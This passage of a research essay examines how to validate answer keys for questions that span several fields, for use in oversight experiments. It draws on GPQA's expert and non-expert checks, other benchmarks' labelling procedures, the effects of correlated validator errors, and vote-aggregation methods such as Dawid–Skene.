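The best-known study, by Flaherty and colleagues, covered 58 cases. According to *Multidisciplinary teams in the clinical care of fibrotic interstitial lung disease*, the participants received information in stages and recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it at each stage. Exchanging information raised their agreement and confidence. A second review, *Diagnosing interstitial lung disease by multidisciplinary discussion*, reports that a later European study found far better agreement between local boards and expert panels than between specialists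 working apart.

The boards also often reach conclusions that their members would not have reached alone. In *The Role of Follow-up Evaluation in the Diagnostic Algorithm*, four clinicians' own diagnoses at the first admission agreed only moderately with the board's, at 0.40 to 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At follow-up, agreement was 0.73 to 0.90, so some of the apparent benefit of discussion may come from having more information. The pathologist's agreement with the board stayed low, at about 0.3 both times, though the first figure is based on only 18 patients. In *A Review of the Multidisciplinary Diagnosis of Interstitial Lung Diseases*, Chaudhuri, Spencer and colleagues (2016) looked back over five years at one British centre and found that the diagnosis often changed after a board's review.

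It is harder to show that the changed diagnoses were more accurate. *Diagnosis and Pharmacologic Management of Fibrotic Interstitial Lung Disease* describes the board's integrated verdict as the gold standard for diagnosis, which leaves nothing to score the board against. Studies use agreement and confidence as substitutes for accuracy, but both would also rise if junior members deferred to a senior one. The boards also differ from the river team, whose chemist has no opinion about the river as a whole. Each board member can at least propose a diagnosis from their own evidence, so the discussion partly compares several opinions on one question.

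The medical evidence therefore supports letting specialists exchange information, but it provides little indication of how often their joint answer is right. Flaherty and colleagues' procedure still seems worth copying for answer keys. Specialists can write down their claims before they talk, then meet to combine them into an answer, recording every change and the reason for it. The writer then has three independent judgements and can see which piece of information changed the answer.

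### Questions that need no integrator

If each possible answer belongs to a different field, specialists can divide up the options instead of the reasoning. For example, a cardiologist can say only that a disease is not cardiovascular. Yin and colleagues send each question to one randomly chosen specialist, who confirms or rules out the single option they are responsible for.

Rejections alone are enough to estimate how often a model is right. A model that gives the correct answer always avoids the option that the specialist has ruled out. With *K* options, a model that gives a wrong answer picks the ruled-out one with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

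accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options and *q* at 90%, the estimate is 70%. The method needs more labels than an ordinary key. For a model that is right half the time on four-option questions, five rejections give the same precision as one confirmed answer.

If the specialists' rejections are correct, an experimenter could use this method to measure an overseer's average accuracy without anyone doing a joining step. But the method produces no answer key for a question whose option the specialist rejected, so the experimenter could not tell an overseer which verdicts were wrong or study why. It also requires options that divide neatly between fields, which rules out the river question.

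### How existing datasets obtained their labels

Some published datasets do deal with combinations of fields, and their checks vary a good deal in what they cover.

*IDRBench* tests whether models can recognise and propose combinations of ideas from different disciplines. Each positive example consists of an interdisciplinary paper and two papers from different disciplines that it cites and whose ideas it combines. Nine students, from fourth-year undergraduates to second-year doctoral students, chose these papers and marked the sentences that describe the combination. Two students annotated each example independently, and the researchers kept it only if both marked it as positive. That left 335 examples.

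Requiring two positive votes guards against one student's careless reading, and the marked sentences let anyone check the label later. But most of the students worked in AI, robotics or other engineering, while nearly 55% of the examples combine computing or electrical engineering with biology, physics or an outside field such as medicine. Both voters could easily have had expertise in the same one of a paper's two fields. Their votes establish that the paper combines two ideas, but not that the combination is scientifically sound. The researchers point out that 80.2% of the papers have been published or are under review, which is some reassurance, although those under review have not yet passed it.

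The negative examples are weaker. One task asks a model whether combining two papers would give a feasible and novel idea, and the researchers made its negative pairs by drawing papers at random from different disciplines. Three people rated 70 of these pairs, and the researchers estimate that 5.8% could in fact form a valid combination. That sounds small, but there are about ten negative pairs for every positive one. If all 335 positive examples are in use, there are some 3,350 negatives, and 5.8% of them is about 194. More than a third of all the workable combinations in the task would then carry the label "no". (With only 70 pairs rated, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2% to 14%.)

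*MTBBench* (2025) imitates a molecular tumour board, where oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and geneticists discuss a cancer patient. GPT-4o generated 390 of its questions, about 26 patients with head and neck cancer, and experts verified them in part. People wrote the other 183, about 40 different patients, with feedback from clinicians. Despite the setting, most of the generated questions concern only one kind of evidence. Of the 15 generated for each patient, ten are about a single type of tissue image or the blood tests, three combine two types of tissue image, and two are about survival and the cancer's return.

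After internal checks, ten outside experts from several countries and hospitals reviewed the questions, some in separate sets and 45 in a shared set. They rated each question and answer "good as is", in need of minor rewording, or inappropriate. Their agreement on the shared questions was high (0.91 overall).

This agreement is about whether an item looks sound to experts who can already see its answer. They did not answer the questions without the key, so they may have accepted answers they would not have reached themselves. The agreement figure also doesn't show how many items they rated as good. The questions imitate a board, but the external review did not use one. A pathologist and a geneticist can both find an item acceptable without working out together how the tissue and the mutations bear on the answer. The keys for the questions about survival and recurrence are more reliable if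 they come from the patients' records, because what happened to the patient also settles the joining step.

*Xpertbench* (2026) comes closest to dividing an answer into component claims. It contains 1,346 professional tasks in areas such as finance, law and medicine. Each task has a list of checkpoints, usually 15 to 40, which a grader marks true or false for each response. Every checkpoint must state a single requirement. A language model drafts the list, and an expert, often the task's author, finalizes it. At least one other expert "in the same domain" reviews each list line by line, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

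Checkpoints that each test a single requirement would suit the river question's component claims. They could also cover the joining step, with a line such as "compares the limit with the 24-hour mean and not with the peak". But someone has to think of that line, and a second expert from the same field is unlikely to notice that it is missing. Even with that line included, if a task has 17 checkpoints of equal weight, a response that gets every component right but joins them wrongly can lose as little as 6% of the marks. *Xpertbench* lets experts give important checkpoints more weight. For a cross-field question, they would need to give the joining step enough weight that a response with the wrong conclusion could not pass.

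Datasets that aim to combine fields also differ in how they choose which fields to combine. Gong and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the questions from 20 scientific domains were, grouped the most similar domains, and had people spot-check that the resulting scenarios made sense, though a sensible scenario can still have a wrong answer. Choosing similar fields may also favour cases in which two fields use the same words differently, and these cases most need a specialist from each field.

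Some builders already have the information they need to find gaps in their reviewers' expertise. Han and colleagues gave their laboratory questions an average of 2.6 sub-field labels each. Before any answers were reworked, comparing those labels with the reviewers' fields would show which questions include a field that no reviewer knew.

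## Testing the answer on experts and non-experts

Reviewers who can see the recorded answer only have to judge whether it seems acceptable, which is easier than working it out. A stricter test is to hide the answer and have people solve the question themselves. GPQA ran this test on two groups. If experts in the question's field reach the recorded answer, that is evidence that the question has one objective answer. In the *non-expert check*, capable people from outside the field try the same question with plenty of time and web access. If they can't reach the recorded answer, that is evidence that the question needs expertise.

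An oversight experiment needs questions that pass both tests, because the experimenter must know the answer and the overseers must not.

### GPQA's procedure

An expert wrote each GPQA question. A second expert in the same domain answered it and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it once. Another expert answered the final version. Three non-experts also tried each question. They spent an average of more than 35 minutes on it, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses.

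Most published scores are for *GPQA Diamond*, a subset of 198 questions. A question could qualify if both expert validators matched the key, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. In addition, no more than one of the three non-experts could have answered correctly, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*.

On the complete set of questions, before any of this selection, expert validators matched the key 65% of the time. GPQA's makers then read all the validators' comments. In a quarter of the cases where the validator and the writer had given different answers, the validator admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives

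65% + 0.25 × 35% = 74%

GPQA's first author concludes that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are probably objective and correct. He expects the true figure to be near the top of that range, because he thinks experts seldom agree with a wrong answer, but he calls this an intuition that no measurement supports.

People sometimes apply these figures to the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, states on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page that experts with doctorates score 65% on the Diamond questions and skilled non-experts score 34%. The 65% is the experts' score on the complete set. The 34% can't be the non-experts' score on Diamond either, because if at most one of three non-experts answered each question correctly, their average is at most 33.3%.

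### A faulty question that experts could answer

One GPQA question mistakenly refers to the Kraus operators of a quantum *state*. Kraus operators belong to a channel, the noisy process that acts on the state, and physicists use them to describe how the noise changes the system.

One validator admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the recorded answer and liked the question a lot. This validator also pointed out that a solver could have found the answer by checking which options satisfied certain mathematical conditions. The other validator noticed the faulty wording and suggested a correction, but the only round of revision was already over, so the wording stayed. One of the coefficients also had a problem. Even so, a physicist who contacted GPQA's first author after the release could tell that the recorded option was right, because it was linear in the state and satisfied the completeness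 condition, which keeps the total probability at one.

So experts can agree with the key even when the question contains a mistake. The answer options helped in this case because the experts could rule some out without relying on the faulty part of the question. In an open-ended version, a solver who started from the wrong coefficient might have derived a different formula with no sign that it was wrong.

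The case also shows a weakness in stopping after one revision. If the last person to test a question finds a fault, it may never be fixed, and if the writer does fix it, nobody has tested the new wording. It seems safer to keep revising until a new validator has answered the final version and found nothing to correct, at least for questions that have already needed a change.

### What 65% agreement can mean

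It is tempting to read 65% agreement as meaning that 65% of the questions are sound. But experts also miss sound questions, and they sometimes match a wrong key. Let *s* be the share of sound items, *a* the chance that a validator matches the key on a sound item, and *f* the chance that a validator matches the key on an unsound one, which is a *false agreement*. Then

agreement = *s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *f*

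On an unsound item with four options, *f* would be about 0.25 if validators guessed, close to zero if they knew the right answer and the key was wrong, and close to one if they shared the writer's misconception. Nobody has measured *f* for GPQA. The table below assumes 0.20.

| | Mostly sound set, weaker validators | Less sound set, stronger validators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sound items (*s*) | 90% | 75% |
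| Accuracy on sound items (*a*) | 70% | 80% |
| Agreement with the key | 65% | 65% |
| Unsound share after two validators must agree, if false agreements are independent | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| The same, if false agreements always coincide | 4.3% | 9.4% |

The two sets have the same agreement rate, although one contains two and a half times as many unsound items as the other. When *f* is 0.20, an agreement rate of 65% could mean that anywhere from 56% to 100% of the items are sound. The share is 56% if experts never miss a sound item, and 100% if they miss 35% of them.

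The admitted mistakes, which make up nearly 9% of all the experts' answers, narrow this range. If every one of them was a real mistake on a sound question, at least 67% of the questions must be sound. But some may not have been, because a validator who has just seen the official answer may admit a mistake too readily, as the validators in the study by Ebadian and colleagues may have done.

A later test points towards the "mostly sound" column. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions when it introduced its o1 model. They scored just under 70%, according to a press article excerpted in Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*. For every Diamond question, at least one of GPQA's two validators had matched the key, but only because the makers had selected the questions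 that way.

If almost all the Diamond questions are sound, *a* was about 0.70 for OpenAI's experts. It should have been no higher on the complete set, because Diamond leaves out many questions that experts had found difficult. With *a* at 0.70 and *f* at 0.20, the formula gives a sound share of 90%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI doesn't explain how closely it matched its experts to the questions, and less well-matched experts would score lower even with the same keys.

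The makers of a new test set could estimate *a* directly by mixing in some items whose answers they can settle beyond reasonable doubt, for example by calculation, and measuring the validators' accuracy on them. The estimate is reliable only if these items are as hard as the others and look no different. Without such items, the agreement rate can still be used to compare two versions of the same set, but not to determine the share of correct keys.

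### When two experts make the same mistake

Requiring a second expert to agree removes most unsound items if the two experts' errors are independent. In the table's "less sound" set, 75 of every 100 items are sound, and both experts match the key on 75 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 48 of them. Of the 25 unsound items, both match the key on 25 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 1. Only one of the 49 items kept is therefore unsound, or about 2%.

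But if the same unsound items mislead both validators, 25 × 0.20 = 5 unsound items survive, making up 9% of the 53 surviving items. The second validator still removes sound items that they happen to answer incorrectly, but no longer removes any unsound items that got past the first.

Real experts probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between their false agreements, both will match a wrong key with probability

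*f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*)

With ρ at 0.5, about 6% of the surviving items in this example are unsound. (This assumes that the experts' mistakes on sound items remain independent. If some sound items are harder than others, more of them will survive and the unsound share will be slightly lower.)

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, uses a similar model for groups of AI systems, in which some problems are harder for every system and some wrong answers are chosen by many of the systems that fail. Liu estimated that four systems would all choose the same wrong answer on 3% of the questions in GPQA Diamond and 14% of those in MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. The estimate was zero for the 2024 and 2025 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition.

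These rates are a poor guide to *f* for human experts. Liu counted every answer that differed from the key as wrong, so in some cases the four models may have been right and the key wrong. The panel was also surprisingly weak. Its consensus answer matched the GPQA key on only 37% of questions, while Vals AI measured 86% for one of the panel's four members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone. The more general finding that shared mistakes are more common in some subjects than others seems more likely to hold for people, since specialists in a field often learn from the same textbooks.

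GPQA's second route into Diamond, through a validator's admitted mistake, could also let in unsound items. Suppose validators concede a quarter of their disagreements with the key, whether the item is sound or not. In the same example with independent errors, six more sound items and two more unsound ones would enter for every 100 submitted, raising the unsound share from 2% to 5%. If only validators who really were wrong conceded, the share would instead fall slightly below 2%. It therefore matters how convincing the admission is. A third person can check "I forgot to convert the units" but not "the official explanation looks right".

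GPQA's first author could think of only one way to measure false agreement itself, which was to have writers and validators sit down together and talk through each question to find out whether they had reached the same answer for the same reasons. It would take less work to have validators write down their reasoning before they see the key, and then compare it with the writer's on a sample of items.

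Yes-or-no questions also make it easier to match a wrong key by chance. On the river question, a validator who guesses will match a wrong key half the time. With *f* at 0.50 and independent errors, 12% of the surviving items in the example would be unsound. Requiring validators to give the 24-hour mean of 10.6 micrograms per litre as well makes an accidental match much less likely.

### What the non-experts' failures show

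The non-experts' 34% is close to the 25% that guessing would give. If they guessed whenever they couldn't find an answer, they found the right one for only about 12% of the questions, even with web access and the 35 minutes. This is good evidence that GPQA's questions, as a group, needed expertise at the time of testing.

Three people are a rather crude test of a single question. If nobody outside the field can answer a four-option question, it still has a 16% chance of being rejected because two or more of the three guess correctly. If half of all outsiders could find the answer and the rest guessed, nearly a third of such questions would still pass because at most one of the three chose the right option. Asking for short exact answers instead of offering options would remove most of the lucky guesses. More validators would reduce both errors, and an experimenter could add them only when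 the first three disagree.

Outsiders, like models, can fail a question because its key is wrong. This is less of a problem when filtering for questions that outsiders fail than for questions that models fail, because outsiders also fail most of the sound questions. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and outsiders match 36% of the right keys and 25% of the wrong ones. Keeping only questions where at most one of three outsiders matched the key raises the share of wrong keys to about 6%. In the earlier example, where models could answer 80% of the sound questions, the filter raised it from 5% to 20%.

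A question is useful when experts and non-experts perform differently on it. If both groups fail, the question may be very hard or faulty, and the non-experts' answers can't help decide which. If only the experts succeed, the answer probably depends on something they know.

The non-expert check also goes out of date. Non-experts with a current AI model may be able to answer questions that they couldn't answer with a search engine, so a question that passes the check one year may fail it the next. The makers should therefore record the date of the check and the tools the non-experts were allowed to use.

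### When every expert is partly an outsider

Both tests depend on a clear division between experts and non-experts, which the river question lacks. If the hydrologist gets the wrong answer, it may only be because she isn't a chemist.

The specialists can still test their component claims without seeing the key. Asking a second chemist "What is the half-life of this solvent in moving water at 10 °C?" is better than asking whether four days is correct. But that question includes the river's temperature, so it can't test whether someone would think to ask for it. Testing the joining step requires asking the whole question.

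One proposed way to test the answer is to have specialists try the question alone and then have a mixed team try it. This design is based on GPQA's expert and non-expert groups.

First, a hydrologist, a chemist and a lawyer each try the whole question. None of them helped write it or has seen the key, and they all have web access and as much time as GPQA's non-experts took. They write down the final answer, the figure it depends on and their reasoning. If one of them reaches 10.6 micrograms per litre by sound reasoning, the question doesn't need several kinds of expertise, even if it mentions several fields.

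Scoring only the "yes" would be a mistake. Three people who guess have an 88% chance of producing at least one "yes", so almost every question would seem to need just one field. The faulty comparison of the peak with the limit would also count as a success.

Second, a mixed team with one specialist from each field tries the question, again without the key. Each member writes down their own part before they talk. They then work out an answer together, with one of them responsible for joining the parts.

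| Specialists alone | Mixed team | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | Reaches the key | The question needs several fields, and the key has some independent support | Keep it |
| One succeeds | Reaches the key | One field and a web search are enough | Keep it as a single-field question, or rewrite it |
| All fail | Reaches another answer | The key is wrong, the question is ambiguous or the team made a mistake | Compare the derivations line by line |
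| One succeeds | Reaches another answer | The team made a mistake, or the lone specialist made the same one as the writer | Compare all three derivations |

A question in the second row may still be useful. If only the hydrologist can solve it alone, an experimenter could use it with overseers who aren't hydrologists.

If possible, the team should be made up of specialists who haven't tried the question alone. If they have already spent half an hour on it, some of the team's success could come from the extra time. If there aren't enough specialists for a new team, the experimenter can give some of them a second attempt alone, lasting as long as the team's meeting, and compare their results with the team's.

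The failure of three specialists is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each had a 30% chance of solving the question alone, all three would fail about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). With two specialists from each field, all six would fail 12% of the time.

A team counts as one validator, even if it has three members, because they discussed the question and may all have accepted the same plausible mistake in joining their parts of the answer. GPQA used another expert for an independent second opinion, but these questions require a second team.

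Teams may also reject many sound questions. With the reliabilities assumed earlier for the component claims and the joining step, a team would reach the right result by sound reasoning on 77% of them. If two teams both had to do so independently, only 60% would pass. Discarding a question after one failure therefore seems wasteful, and it seems better to look first at where the derivations differ. A difference in a single number, such as the half-life, is quick to trace and may not involve the rest of the answer.

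### What the tests cost

GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting its first author's salary. He roughly estimates that each question took 30 minutes to write, 15 minutes for each of two expert validations and 20 minutes for each of three non-expert validations. That is two hours of work at almost $100 an hour, or about $200 a question. At that rate, $120,000 would pay for around 600 questions. Only 198 became Diamond questions, so the cost per Diamond question was about $600.

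For the cross-field design, suppose each specialist works alone for 35 minutes, as GPQA's non-experts did, and a team of three meets for 45 minutes. The meeting time is a guess.

| Test | Working time per question | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA's five validations | 90 minutes | $150 |
| Three specialists, each alone | 105 minutes | $175 |
| One mixed team of three | 135 minutes | $225 |
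| A second mixed team | 135 minutes | $225 |

The solo attempts and one team would cost $400 a question, $250 more than GPQA's validations. A second team would raise the total to $625. If about a third of the questions were kept, as in GPQA, producing a set of 200 would require testing 600. That would cost $240,000 with one team and $375,000 with two, not including pay for the question writers.

Running the solo attempts first reduces this cost. If a third of the questions turned out not to need several fields, only 400 would go on to a team, and the cost with one team would fall to $195,000. The makers could also have a second team test the key only on the questions they most want to keep.

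These figures are probably too low, since lawyers may charge more than the scientists who worked on GPQA, and three busy people are harder to schedule than one. Finding experts may also be harder than paying them, because GPQA's first author found that the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. A project therefore has to appeal to their interest in the work. A cross-field project has to recruit successfully in every field at once, because a missing lawyer can hold up a question that the hydrologist and the chemist have finished.

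Fifty questions that went through both stages with two teams would probably be more useful for an oversight experiment than 200 that someone had only approved, although 50 may be too few to detect a small difference between two methods.

### When the models are better than the validators

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond with one attempt per question, and OpenAI reported that it was the first model to beat the company's human experts on the test. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The top model in Vals AI's table is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer distinguish them, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the test among its "legacy" evaluations.

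These scores provide some evidence about the keys. If only 74% of the Diamond questions were sound, a model could reach 96.3% only by getting every sound question right and matching the key on 86% of the unsound ones. That would be hard to do by reasoning about science, but possible if the model had seen the published answers in training or had become good at predicting question writers' mistakes, which GPQA's first author thought might happen eventually. Without such effects, the low end of his range looks very unlikely.

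Disagreement with the key is also stronger evidence that the key is wrong when it comes from a high-scoring solver. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong, and any solver matches a wrong key a quarter of the time. When an expert who answers 70% of the questions with correct keys correctly disagrees with a key, the key is wrong in about 7% of cases. For a model that answers 98% of those questions correctly, the figure is 54%. Such a model would match 96% of the keys overall, about the same as today's leading models. The keys are the same in both cases, but the model makes so few mistakes that faulty keys account for more than half of its apparent errors.

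In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine problems from six widely used test sets. In three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists looked at 152 questions that a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared to get wrong on every attempt. They attributed four of these failures to the model and the other 148 to the question, its answer key or the grading program. In two of the three sets, the grading program was mostly at fault. Specialists in condensed matter theory had written the 50 questions in another set, CMT-Benchmark, but the physicists repaired 29 of them and dropped one.

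The physicists in this audit could see both the model's answers and the reference solutions. They may sometimes have deferred to the model's derivation because it was fluent, just as validators may defer to an official explanation. In the three public-source sets, they looked only at questions the model seemed to have failed, so they would have missed any wrong key that agreed with the model's answer.

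The evidence so far on GPQA Diamond itself covers a handful of questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method to find questions on which stronger models move away from the recorded answer. It found six among 165 Diamond questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a different option. The paper treats the recorded answers as correct because non-experts can't settle whether they are, and suggests that the stronger models chose options written to mislead non-experts. That may be right, but such options should mislead weaker models at least as often. The same pattern would appear if the recorded answer were wrong and only the stronger models could work out the right one.

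*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three Diamond questions. Independent evidence suggests that one has a wrong key, another is ambiguous, and the third lists the same wrong option twice. On two Diamond questions, including the one whose key is probably wrong, all seven of the paper's model runs chose the same option, which differed from the key. According to the paper, such agreement is a reason to review the key but doesn't prove an error, because models can lack the same knowledge or misread a question in the same way.

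It makes sense to have several strong models try a new cross-field question after the specialists and teams have recorded their answers, because a validator who has seen a model's persuasive solution can no longer give an independent answer. If the models agree on a different answer, the question's makers can ask the team to check the step where the derivations diverge. If the models agree on the recorded answer, there could still be a mistake, especially in the step that joins the fields, where the models and the team may have made the same natural assumption.

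## Combining several judgements into one label

Validators who check a claim separately may give different answers, which the makers of the test set must then combine into one label. The simplest method is to take the majority answer. How reliable that answer is depends on how accurate the validators are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### When more voters help

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. His theorem applies to a choice between two answers and assumes that voters are equally accurate, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). If each validator is right 70% of the time, the majority answer is right 78% of the time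 with three validators and 90% with nine.

By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when each validator is more likely to be wrong than right. If a tempting mistake cuts each validator's accuracy to 40%, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

Adding weaker voters can also make a good panel worse. If a specialist who is right 90% of the time votes with two outsiders who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 87% of the time. The outsiders overrule her when she is right in 8% of all cases, and when she is wrong in only 5%.

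Independent judgements are hard to get, because even validators who have never spoken may have consulted the same handbook. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels vote on shared evidence. Adding members to such a panel brings the majority closer to what that evidence suggests, but the evidence may be misleading. If a standard handbook misleads chemists on one claim in ten, the majority vote of a thousand chemists who rely on it will still be wrong on about one claim in ten.

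Researchers have measured this effect in panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors, then

effective number of votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

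"Wrong" here means differing from the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which they disagreed, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and to about two on a separate task with fixed answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges even when they were unanimous.

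None of this gives the correlation for human specialists, and nobody seems to have measured it on cross-field questions. If the correlation were 0.3, which is only a guess, three validators would provide as much information as 1.9 independent votes.

### Weighting votes by competence

A weighted vote uses what the makers know about each validator. In the river question, the 24-hour mean exceeds the limit only if the solvent's half-life in the river is above about 3.4 days. Three validators judge whether it is. The chemist, who is right on 90% of such claims, says yes. The hydrologist and the lawyer, who are working outside their fields and are right on 70%, both say no.

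A simple majority gives "no". To weight the votes, compare how likely each one would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The chemist says yes to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so her vote multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9. An outsider says no to 30% of true claims and 70% of false ones, so each "no" multiplies the odds by 3/7. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false at the start, the odds of "yes" are

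9 × (3/7)² = 1.65 to 1

which is a probability of 62%. The chemist narrowly wins. A third outsider who said no would tip the label the other way, with "no" at 59%.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions behind it:

| Assumption | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| As above | 62% |
| The chemist is right 80% of the time | 42% |
| Only one in three such claims is true | 45% |
| The two outsiders relied on the same source and always make the same mistakes | 79% |

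In the last row the two outsiders count as one, because the second tells us nothing that the first did not.

The makers of an answer key have to weight the votes separately for each component claim, because a chemist is not an expert on claims about the law. Suppose a chemist, a lawyer and an expert in a third field are each right on 90% of claims in their own field and 70% of the rest. If the chemist votes "yes" on a chemistry claim and the other two vote "no", weights based on these accuracies give "yes" a probability of 62%. If each person checks equal numbers of claims from all three fields, their average accuracy is 77%. Weighting every vote by that average would lower the probability of "yes" to 23% and change the label to "no".

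The label can also depend on whether validators vote on the claims or on the final answer. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if two claims are both true. One validator accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each claim has a two-to-one majority, so combining the claims gives "yes", but two of the three validators would answer "no". When each claim belongs to a different field, it seems better to settle the claims first, with the right weights for each, and then check how they are combined. For that check, the weights should reflect how well each validator has combined claims before, since a good chemist may be poor at it.

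### Estimating competence without an answer key

The weights above came from known accuracies. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method for medical records, in which several clinicians may record the same fact about a patient differently.

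Their model estimates how common each true answer is and, for each validator, the chance of giving each answer when a particular answer is true. It therefore distinguishes a validator who says "yes" too often from one who says "no" too often. It also gives a probability for every possible label on every item. The fit works as follows:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treating these guesses as correct, estimate each validator's error rates and how common each answer is.
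3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer on each item, by the same multiplication as in the weighted vote.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing, counting an item that is 80% likely to be "yes" as 0.8 of a "yes" and 0.2 of a "no".

In an invented example, Ann, Ben and Cai judge 100 yes-or-no claims, about half of them true. All three agree on 60. Cai disagrees with the other two on 25, Ben on 10 and Ann on 5. Judged against the majority, Ann is right on 95 claims, Ben on 90 and Cai on 75. Given these accuracies, the majority's answer has a probability of only 59% on the five claims where Ann was outvoted. That raises her estimated accuracy a little, which lowers the majority's probability again. If each person is equally accurate on true and false claims, the estimates eventually settle at 98% for Ann, 86% for Ben and 71% for Cai, and Ann's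 answer on those five claims has a probability of 79%.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the model favours one annotator's answer over a majority of two even more strongly. Two mediocre annotators choose a category that covers 20% of items, and a better one chooses the category that covers the other 80%. The model gives the majority's answer a probability of only 11%. This is partly because that category is rarer, but the probability would still be only 34% if the two categories were equally common.

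### What breaks the estimate

The model assumes that validators' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose Ann is a specialist who is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Cai take all their answers from the same handbook, which is right 70% of the time. All three will agree on about 66 of 100 claims, and Ben and Cai will agree against Ann on the other 34. Under the independence assumption, the simplest explanation is that Ben and Cai are never wrong, so the model would estimate their accuracy at 100% and Ann's at 66%, and would record the handbook's answer every time.

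Real panels are less extreme, but the assumption still causes problems. On one of Kohli's datasets, the Dawid–Skene labels were slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%), and on another they were slightly more accurate. Even weighting the models by their measured accuracy hardly helped.

The other difficulty is a shortage of answers. With two validators, the makers can observe only how often the two agree. An agreement rate of 85% fits one perfect validator and one who is right 85% of the time, but it also fits two who are each right 92% of the time. With a third validator, the makers can work out each one's accuracy, but only under the simplifying assumptions in Ann's example.

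The full model needs many more estimates. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), it has *L*(*L* − 1) free parameters per validator for *L* possible answers, which is two for yes-or-no claims and 12 for questions with four options. If accuracy varies across three fields, a validator answering four-option questions needs 36.

A specialist may check only 20 claims in a field. Even if the answer key's makers knew the true answers and she got 18 right, her real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Her vote should multiply the odds in favor of her answer by about 2 at the low end of that range and by about 35 at the high end.

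Passonneau and Carpenter had far more data. They paid 228 online workers to identify which dictionary sense each of 45 words had in about 1,000 sentences per word. They collected 20 to 25 labels per sentence, for $15,000 in total. For 42 of the words, the model gave about 80% or more of the estimated labels a probability above 0.99. They point out that the model does not require this many labels per item, and that margins should be wider than calculated when errors are correlated. Collecting 20 labels from specialists who spend 35 minutes on each, at $100 an hour, would cost nearly $1,200 per claim.

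Some extensions, such as the GLAD model described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), also estimate how difficult each item is. This accounts for one reason people fail on the same items, but the model must then estimate an extra value for every item, and three or four validators hardly provide enough judgements for that.

A small cross-field project is probably better off measuring accuracy directly on settled claims, as suggested earlier. The makers can calculate one accuracy figure for all specialists judging claims in their own fields and another for all outsiders, then use the two figures to weight the votes. This ignores differences between individuals, but it requires two estimates instead of dozens.

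### Asking people to predict other people's answers

Sometimes most validators make a mistake that the few who are right can predict. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that uses such predictions. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method then chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

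Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to say yes. If 60% say yes and the average prediction for "yes" is 80%, then "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is chosen as the answer.

Asking how confident people are doesn't solve the problem reliably. In the Philadelphia example, both groups were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that even ideal reasoners can give the same votes with the same confidence on two questions that have opposite answers.

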